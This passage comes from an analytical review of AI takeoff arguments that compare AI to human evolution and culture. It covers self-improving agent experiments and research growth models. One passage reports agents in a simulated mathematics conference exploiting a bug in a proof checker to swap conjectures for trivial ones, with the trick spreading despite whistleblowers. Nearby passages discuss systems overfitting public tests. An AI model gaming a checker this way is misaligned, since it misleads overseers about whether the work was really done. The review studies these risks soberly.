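This is an extreme version of Christiano's 1/p limit, where p is the probability that humans would have risen abruptly if there were no general tendency towards jumps. Here p is close to 1. If p is 0.9, the human case could raise a 20 per cent belief in such a tendency to at most 22 per cent, and if p is 1, it could not raise it at all. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is still some evidence unless Pope is certain of his explanation, but it could be too little to matter. Mowshowitz later granted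 that if the human outcome was so predictable, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it and leave evolution aside.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagreed about the mechanisms. Mowshowitz saw a close parallel between AI systems doing AI research and people working out how to train other people. He compared AI systems that seek out data to parents and teachers who prepare material for children. Because culture consists of such activities, he saw no reason to expect a smaller acceleration from the AI versions. Pope considered the first parallel weak and the second moderate. He objected to judging risk by resemblance at all, and wanted forecasters to build a causal model of each process and transfer only what the two causal models share.

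Mowshowitz also asked why the inner process would need billions of times more optimisation, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Pope overstated what culture released when he wrote in his reply that about nine orders of magnitude of extra optimisation power were put to effective use. By his own arithmetic, people used only about five of the nine.

Mowshowitz argued that a takeoff driven by AI research would be sharp enough by listing how long each stage of history had lasted. Land animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years, primates for tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* for hundreds of thousands, farming for millennia, industry for centuries and the information age for decades. He expected the next stages to last years and then months. The list is weaker evidence than it looks because every stage runs up to the present, and any series of increasingly recent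 milestones will produce shrinking intervals. The last two entries are also forecasts. Pope replied that a fast takeoff isn't necessarily a sharp left turn, which also requires existing alignment methods to fail, so the two disagreed less about speed than their titles suggest.

### Doubts about what culture did

Pope's choice of a p close to 1 depended on his explanation of why human abilities took off. In his 2023 reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit argued that nobody knows why they did. He pointed out that animals pass on far more than genes. Parents teach or set an example, hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Since animals already had so many ways around the genetic bottleneck, he thought it suspicious that getting past it should still have offered an enormous benefit.

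He also cited mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which he took as a sign that monkeys can learn a lot by watching. That inference is weak, because recognising an action is easier than reproducing it. The capuchins in Dean and colleagues' experiment, for instance, never solved the whole puzzle box.

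Pope's arithmetic strengthens Kulveit's objection. If brain updates and genetic updates count equally, culture overtakes genetic evolution once a species passes on one in 1.26 billion of its brain updates. Chimpanzees that learn to crack nuts from their elders surely pass on a larger share than that, yet chimpanzees have not had a cultural takeoff.

Pope answered that other animals already pass on as much learning as they can. If each generation can pass on at most ten skills, every new generation starts life ten skills ahead of where its genes alone would put it, but the lead never grows. Humans differed, in his view, because the amount they could pass on kept increasing. Kulveit doubted that capacity was the limit. He thought it more likely that animals could have copied more, but that the benefit was too small to make it worthwhile.

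He offered another account, in which culture was a second evolutionary process. An idea spreads like an infection if each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Once ideas crossed that threshold, they could vary and compete, and this process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and division of labour much faster than genetic evolution could have.

On this account, a small discovery could have mattered more than the amount of information people could transmit. Kulveit imagined a world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits, about 16 characters of text, casts a spell that raises their fitness by 50 per cent. A species could be able to pass on far longer messages for millions of years without finding that string. He compared the invention of language to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry much more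 data.

If AI progress could depend on such a discovery, existing hardware and models might have a lot of unused potential. Kulveit thought AI learning was plainly inefficient. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, none of it carried over to a new conversation. But he didn't argue that the human past makes a jump in AI likely. He thought we know too little about what happened to our ancestors to draw many clear lessons for AI. His objections make p in the 1/p limit uncertain but don't show that it is low.

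It isn't clear which event was the human sharp left turn. One of Kulveit's readers argued that early *Homo sapiens* were only moderately more capable than other hominids, and that farming is a better candidate. But farming is hard to explain on either Pope's or Kulveit's account. People had been passing on language and skills for tens of thousands of years before farming, so neither a newly opened channel nor a single lucky discovery explains why farming began independently in many places within a few thousand years. A common outside cause, such as the milder climate after the last ice age, fits that pattern better.

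### A nearly fixed stock of human knowledge

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, a 2022 post, also attributes the human jump to culture, but focuses on how much there was to learn. Among early humans, the stock of culture and the ability to learn it grew together, as in Henrich's feedback loop. Language models, by contrast, have always had an enormous stock of human writing to learn from. That stock stays roughly the same from one model to the next, so the models' ability should rise gradually as they get better at using it. The post presents this as supporting Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures.

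The difference can be large. Suppose ability equals learning skill multiplied by the stock of knowledge. A tenfold rise in skill then raises ability 10,000-fold if the stock also grows from 1 unit to 1,000, but only tenfold if the stock stays at 1,000.

But even if the library is fixed, the share of it that a reader can use may jump rather than grow steadily. If an advanced textbook makes sense only to someone who has understood ten earlier ones, a slight improvement in comprehension could make many books understandable at once. The post acknowledges this possibility but calls it unlikely because language models had been improving steadily.

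The argument also applies only until AI systems add significantly to human knowledge. Up to that point the stock of knowledge stays roughly constant, but afterwards better learners increase what there is to learn, as they did among early humans. The fixed stock is therefore at most a reason to expect gradual progress up to the start of takeoff.

### Byrnes and learning without a teacher

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies both brains and AI safety, reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He preferred to compare the human genome to the code that developers write, and within-lifetime learning to training. Evolution then corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings in the code. But Byrnes thought a sharp left turn was still likely under this comparison.

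Byrnes argued that open-ended progress needs three things: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. Pope had concentrated on how well humans and language models transmit ideas, which falls under the first. Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models in January 2025 largely lacked the ability to select good ideas and build on them. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists remove discredited ideas from textbooks. A language model's correction lasted only for the conversation, unless its developers retrained it.

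His example of the full combination is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero also improved without new data, but it relied on the rules of chess to determine who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide a similar external check in mathematics. The mathematicians don't need one, because they can tell fairly well whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice.

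Pope had considered self-teaching in his reply to Mowshowitz. A model can produce many answers, a judge can score them, and training on the best ones can produce a better model, which repeats the process. This works as long as the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. If a judge picks the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time, each choice brings, on average, 80 per cent of the gain a perfect judge would bring. At 55 per cent accuracy, it brings 10 per cent. Pope expected judges to become unreliable in most fields, since no quick test shows which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

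Byrnes thought Pope underrated judgement and overrated data. A scientist with good judgement knows which experiment to run and what to make of the result, which is why some researchers learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. Byrnes also considered the cynical objection that fields without decisive tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made hardly any progress in 50 years. He called this too strong but granted it a "kernel of truth". If the objection is mostly right, even an AI with human-like judgement would advance quickly only where it can test its ideas.

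To put evolution aside, Byrnes told a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human brains 100,000 years ago, leaves, and comes back today. Humans surprise her more than any other species she has designed, because they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same kind of brain, and nobody gave them larger brains or better lessons from outside. Byrnes answered Pope by denying that this was a single transition from no science to some science, and he was confident that Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years. The same reply applies to Vinding, who called the step from chimpanzees to modern humans unrepeatable, because accumulating knowledge can continue to transform what a species is able to do even though the species can start accumulating it only once.

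A reader of the review still expected slow progress. He cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing needed for training rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much computing. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is a separate route from both scaling up and automated AI research. He compared automated AI research to ancient people breeding cleverer children, and noted that their descendants became vastly more capable without this.

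Byrnes said the change might come from one training run with a better method, but he thought a more gradual transition was more likely, perhaps over a couple of years.

### Three ways to compare training with the human past

Soares treats AI training as evolution, and Byrnes treats it as a lifetime of learning. Pope compares it sometimes to lifetime learning and sometimes to culture, because a model in training is constantly updated, as a brain is, and also inherits other people's knowledge, as people do through culture.

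| | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning | Training as cultural transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the trained model | A newborn brain, ready to learn quickly | An educated adult | A generation that has absorbed what earlier ones knew |
| Main weakness of the comparison | Training keeps what a model learns, but genes don't record what an animal learns | Adults go on learning, but the models of early 2025 had fixed parameters after release | People correct and select what they hand on, but a model mostly absorbs what others wrote |
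| Implication for speed | Abrupt, once learning inside the AI can accumulate | Gradual, in step with computing, data and better methods | Gradual while the stock of knowledge is fixed, then faster as AI systems add to it |
| Effect of learning after deployment | Saves learning that would otherwise vanish | Lets ability keep rising without a new training run | Shortens the time between one improvement and the next |

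Learning after deployment makes all three comparisons more favourable to a fast takeoff, but Pope and Byrnes would measure the change differently. In Pope's terms, the gain depends on how much deployed systems learn and then lose. If a developer used ten times as much computing to run a model as to train it, and found a way to turn all of that computing into lasting knowledge, the total computing that produces lasting knowledge would rise elevenfold. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the one Pope attributes to culture.

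Byrnes argues that the amount of computing is the wrong measure. Human brains had about as much computing power 100,000 years ago as they have now, and the difference between then and now is what people have built up since. He thinks the important change would be from a system that stops improving when training ends to one that can keep improving itself for as long as it runs.

That doesn't determine how quickly it would improve. Humans could already learn in an open-ended way when Ev left, but they took most of 100,000 years to invent farming. An AI would have obvious advantages. If a million copies each worked for a day and pooled what they had learned, they would gain about 2,700 years of experience, although much of it would overlap. The copies would still have to find out which of their conclusions were true.

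### Human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares used human evolution again in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where it serves as a warning about goals. Soares described the warning in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI may do roughly what its developers want while it is weak, but that small deviations in training can become very large once it is smarter.

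They also use the human case when discussing takeoff speed. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book, they suggest that AI might be missing one last piece, and that a system that gained it could pull away from its rivals as humanity pulled away from other animals. They think a dozen factors could be that piece, and they also mention AI systems that build smarter AI systems. But they write that their main conclusion doesn't depend on such thresholds. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone whether takeoff is fast or slow, and regard a possible fast takeoff as a reason to act soon.

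This claim about speed is more modest than the one Yudkowsky made in 2013, when he used the hominid record to argue that returns to intelligence are high. Pope's arithmetic does little to weaken it, because one example is enough to show that thresholds can exist. The claim also includes no estimate of how likely a threshold is in AI, and Pope accepted that a fast takeoff is possible.

Critics have therefore concentrated on goals. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* challenged one of the book's central arguments. It is part of a series on controlling the motivations and options of powerful AI systems well enough to use their labour safely. Pope had already disputed the evolutionary premise in 2023. He argued that each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained in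 one environment and then deployed in another.

Others deny that humans have failed by evolution's standard. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell, replying to Kulveit, noted that there are about 8 billion people and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Byrnes found such numbers less persuasive, arguing that if people really wanted as many descendants as possible, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Either way, an AI that shares its developers' goals could improve just as quickly as one that doesn't.

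## Experiments on AI systems that build on one another's work, 2023 to 2026

Pope and Byrnes argued about what would happen if AI systems could keep what they learn and build on it. Researchers have since built small systems that do this, so experiments can now test part of the comparison with human history. These experiments fall under the three loops that Genewein and colleagues distinguish: "genetic" (changes to an AI's code or hardware design), "memetic" (reuse of its outputs) and "cooperative" (division of labour).

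The loops are harder to separate in AI than in people. A design file is also data, though of a special kind, because it describes the system that uses it. Developers can also train a new model on the best outputs of an old one, which turns something like culture into something like inborn ability. In people, knowledge from a textbook doesn't pass into the genes. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AI systems can also edit their own design quickly and in detail, which people can't.

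### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate program. The language models then propose changes, and the highest-scoring programs enter a database that supplies material for the next round. This process has variation, inheritance and selection, but a person decides what counts as success.

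Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit change that Google adopted for an upcoming AI chip. According to Google Cloud, it found a way to schedule tasks that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

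Progress in systems of this kind tends to level off. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the systems' dependence on what the language model already knows, and add a step that searches for outside research. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on problems in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 rounds of changes in each run.

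They call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, and most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before.

Much of the later progress on the mathematical problems came from adjusting the programs' numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned these settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. The edits most likely to raise a score brought in outside software libraries, which people had already written, but the automatic labels for that category were unreliable, so this finding is tentative.

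### Agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. It is named after a theoretical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

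The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent takes the coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

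After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents invented better ways to edit files and learned to try several solutions and let a model choose among them. When the original agent did all the editing instead, the gains soon tapered off.

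The archive has no counterpart in biology, where an extinct ancestor cannot have new offspring. It let the system recover from bad edits, and the system improved much less without the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

Two successors changed how the search works. The Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added edits based on comparing either one agent's attempts at two tasks or two lineages' attempts at the same task.

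| System | Model taking the tests | New agents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (SWE-bench), o3-mini (Polyglot) | 80 | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 68.3% to 73.3% | 50.8% to 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 68.3% to 78.3% | 50.8% to 93.2% |

The last two rows are directly comparable because both systems started from the same agent and had the same budget. On SWE-bench they differ by only three tasks out of 60. The difference on Polyglot is much larger, but when Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages, the Mendel machine's final score fell to 74.6 per cent, slightly below the Huxley machine's.

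Hanson argued in 2008 that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes could not cross between species. The Mendel machine has no such barrier between lineages. An agent can read how a distant relative solved a task and adapt the method to its own code, which is closer to learning by watching than to inheriting genes.

Some of the gains were specific to the test. The Mendel agent that gained 42 percentage points on Polyglot gained only 10 on a harder version of SWE-bench and 13 on a multilingual version. The Huxley agent got slightly worse on the harder version.

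All of these systems changed the code around a language model but not the model itself. This is more like humans acquiring better tools and working habits than evolving better brains. How much the changes helped also depended on the model. The Darwin machine's best agent raised o3-mini's score from 23 to 33 per cent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19 to 59.5 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and so improve the model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

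A run of the Darwin machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or one new agent every four hours. A human generation of 30 years is about 60,000 times longer. But most of the work in these loops is testing. The Mendel machine carried out 200 evaluations and only 24 edits, and an evaluation and an edit used broadly similar amounts of computing. If they used the same amount, edits that needed no computing would save only about a tenth of the total. Quick access to the design therefore does little to speed up the loop unless testing is also quick.

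### Learning from earlier generations

The memetic loop does not require a change to the system's design. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple agents could accumulate knowledge by watching their predecessors. The agents learned by trial and error to guess a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals on a grid in the right order, or to find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. The digit task was modelled on an experiment in which people memorised sequences, and what each person recalled was given to the next person to memorise.

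Each new generation could watch the best agent of the previous one, but the chance of seeing it fell steadily to zero, so by the end the learners had to act without it. Cook and colleagues found that the generations did better on all three tasks than single agents with the same total experience in one long lifetime.

In one version, every generation trained a new neural network from scratch. On the digit task, agents needed only one round of passing on knowledge to beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. The lone agent had settled too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of its network also helped, but combining resets with generations worked best. So some of the benefit of generations came from starting fresh, and the rest from inherited knowledge.

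On the digit task, agents that had trained alongside nearly perfect demonstrators relied too much on copying and later accumulated less. Demonstrators that acted almost at random did not help either. In Henrich's model of lost skills, more accurate copying always helps, but the model doesn't include learners who stop exploring because copying works so well.

These agents had advantages that people rarely have. Every task had a correct answer, the agents received exact rewards, and the experimenters used those rewards to choose which agents the next generation would watch.

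Without such selection, reuse can destroy knowledge. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had generated. The models gradually lost the variety of the original data, a process called model collapse. A ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of generated data can stop models from improving as their training sets grow.

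Rare knowledge disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If a generation of models misses the fact, later generations cannot learn it from that generation's output. Small human populations can lose skills in a similar way, as may have happened in Tasmania.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoid this collapse if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on 1,000 measurements, with an expected squared error of v. If each generation replaces the data with 1,000 values drawn from the last estimate, it adds another v to the error. If it adds the 1,000 new values to all the earlier ones, each new error has less weight than the one before:

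Error after n generations, replacing the data = nv

Error after n generations, keeping all the data = v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the error is 100v in the first case and 1.63v in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65v. Keeping the original data prevents the decline, much as libraries keep people from losing knowledge. But the error never falls below v, because values drawn from an estimate contain no new information about the quantity being measured.

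The loop has to add something to make progress. Genewein and colleagues point to systems that use extra computing to improve their answers, then train on the improved versions, as AlphaZero did in board games. They think this method, together with simulations and practice in interactive environments, might overcome the shortage of new human text for training. The method requires a way to tell that an answer has improved.

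### Groups of agents and the division of labour

Specialisation saves people years of learning, since a surgeon doesn't also have to learn to farm. Copies of one language model have the same training, so a copy told to act as a surgeon knows no more medicine than one told to act as a farmer. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that these groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

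Parallel work can still be valuable because developers can add agents quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours if it diverted computers from other work, or within weeks if it installed new ones. Training that many more human researchers would take years.

How agents in a group are connected also affects what the group discovers. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and colleagues had agents play a game in which they combined elements to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which all the agents were always connected to one another. One possible reason, cited by Cook and colleagues, is that populations of similar agents become less diverse when they have more opportunities to learn from one another. Human groups also tend to accumulate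 more improvements when they are only partly connected.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents did take on different roles. The agents attended a simulated conference, where they had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the problems became too hard, one agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then became whistleblowers. They pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They could not punish anyone, so the cheating continued.

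The agents in this experiment invented a technique, passed it on and responded to it collectively, much as people do in human culture. But their roles were social and didn't make the group better at mathematics. For a cooperative loop, specialisation would also have to save resources, and the group would have to use those savings to support more members and finer specialisation. None of these experiments tested that. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this loop will matter much for AI.

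### What tests the improvements

The conference agents kept a technique that worked only because their test was faulty. Many practical human techniques had an independent test, since a badly made trap caught no food whatever its maker believed. Such tests were slow and often hard to interpret, and people kept useless medical treatments for centuries, but nobody could change the result by editing the scoring system. A machine loop needs a similarly independent test that is also fast. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of providing one the "evaluation problem".

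Faster search can make an imperfect test more misleading. Suppose a system generates 100 equally good programs, and a test measures each with a typical random error of 2 percentage points. The highest scorer will look about 5 points better than average. With 10,000 equally good programs, it will look nearly 8 points better.

Pelleriti and colleagues rescored competitive programming solutions from four systems on hidden tests that the systems could not use. Two of the systems had fitted their programs too closely to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems examined. On one problem, one system's rating on the hidden tests rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

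*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar experience with AlphaEvolve in safety research. The researchers typically ran it briefly, found that results on separate data lagged behind the score it was improving, worked out why, and repaired the test themselves before running it again for longer. They recommend such systems for problems that they can express as one or a few numbers.

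Formal proof comes closest to an ideal test. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically, so a system can try a huge number of arguments and keep only the valid ones. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in one batch, many with proofs in Lean. The checker still needs protection from tampering, as the simulated conference shows, and it doesn't assess which theorems are worth proving.

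There is no such test for judging research papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a self-improving system predict whether machine learning conferences would accept papers. After 100 rounds it predicted 71 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 63 per cent for an existing AI reviewer. But the score measures agreement with human decisions, which vary from one reviewer to another. A system that recognised good papers better than the reviewers did would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

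Most steps in AI research fall between these extremes. A developer can measure directly whether a program runs faster, but may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new design produces a more capable model. As AI surpasses people, developers also lose the ability to check its answers against human ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could help create new tests, or that developers could judge systems by their contribution to open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Feedback on such goals is usually sparse, which would slow the loop.

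### Whether gains speed up later gains

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at improving. If each of 80 edits adds half a point, the score rises by 40 points, but the last edit adds no more than the first. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, and point out that a fixed method of improvement can keep producing better agents.

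The Darwin Gödel Machine provides indirect evidence. It did better when improved agents made the edits than when the original agent made all of them, so some of its gains must have helped produce others. However, its method for deciding what to change was fixed, and coding tests could measure skill at self-editing only because self-editing is a coding task.

*Hyperagents* tested the improver more directly. Each agent had one part that performed tasks and another that edited the whole agent, including itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first ran the system on reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots. They then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the editing part fixed during this test, so any difference had to come from what the agents had already learned.

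| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that performs tasks | 10 points |
| Only the editor | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The experienced editors had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for ideas about what had worked. One editor noted that its last change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and planned a correction. Such notes resemble culture more than genes, although the system had added the ability to keep them by rewriting its own code.

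This is clear evidence that earlier gains can speed up later ones. However, the starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from simply learning to submit an answer.

The early advantage from experience also faded. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the editors keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with experience from the other tasks reached 64 per cent and agents without it reached 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

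The other experiments have not shown each round of improvement shortening the next either. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude from their review that current self-improvement consistently levels off and still depends on outside tests. AlphaEvolve does complete a loop, because Gemini models propose its changes and one of those changes made Gemini faster to train. But that change cut training time by only 1 per cent, which is weak feedback. It would take 69 such savings, each applied to the remaining time, to halve the training time.

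The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting acceleration. A test score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so even a system improving faster and faster would appear to slow down as it approached the maximum. Most of the experiments kept the underlying language model fixed, which limits what better tools and notes can achieve. Genewein and colleagues call for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early results when a loop will level off. Researchers would need longer runs, tests without a ceiling and systems that can also improve their own models to develop such laws.

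## Growth models and measured rates of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

The experiments with self-improving programs ran for days or weeks on a few tasks, so they can't show how much an AI company's research would speed up. Such a company improves its models with thousands of people, a huge stock of chips and constant experiments. Some forecasters therefore stopped asking which historical process AI most resembles and began to estimate the quantities that determine its growth rate. In an early example from 2021, Tom Davidson used growth models like Kremer's to examine whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Two years later he published a model of AI research itself, with sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones.

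Davidson's model uses human brains only as a hint about one parameter, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all human jobs than AI that can do a fifth of them. Brain size differs between more and less able people by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. The differences between successive language models suggest a larger one. Davidson settled on a range from tenfold to a billionfold, with the most weight near 10,000-fold, and readers can change the number to see how the forecast changes.

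One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why he expected the last stage to be quick. If 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AI can do the research, it will take 4 million researcher-years. A company that had just trained such an AI might be able to run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the hardware used for training. With that many copies, the next doubling would take about two weeks, though Davidson's own answer was about a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers do 5,000 times the work of 20,000, and that they never have to wait for computing time.

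### An equation for research on AI

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 62 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. Jones attributed steady growth to a steady increase in the number of researchers.

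AI could make that number depend on the technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If AI does all the work, the amount of research labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the loop in Kremer's population model, with copies of software in place of children. If the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, software progress speeds up even though the company buys no more chips. This happens when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers from each doubling more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

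| λ | β | Exponent | Each doubling compared with the last | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | After 5.3 years |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | After 14.9 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Same length | Never |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer | Never |

Researchers usually try to estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put it at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They relied heavily on earlier estimates from several areas of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe that evidence as imperfect and mixed.

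Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress ten. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate odds that three feedback loops could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for better chip designs and technology, and 80 per cent for making more chips. The loops judged most likely to sustain acceleration depend on factories, which take longer to respond.

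Economists who model the whole economy also disagree about how much automating research can raise growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. When they simulated full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, their model reached infinity within six years.

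AI research could also speed up simply because companies can run more AI systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of systems companies can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, by multiplying a 2.5-fold increase in hardware by a tenfold fall in the computing each system needs. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal one year, at 1 unit each, the total would rise from 2 units to about 26 the next, even if AI kept improving at the same rate. This could produce a fast takeoff even if the exponent were below 1, but only while the trends in hardware and efficiency lasted.

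### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. The severity of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing. More careful thought can make up for missing experiments if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops extra researchers from helping.

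The next table shows total research effort, starting from 1, when research labour grows but computing power stays fixed. Labour and computing have equal weight at the start.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 |

Davidson's 2023 model used a value of σ equivalent to 0.67, which he took from the economic settings he considered most similar. At that value, even infinitely many researchers could do at most four times the original work. Whitfill and Wu point out that if σ is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

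Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, computing and labor are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

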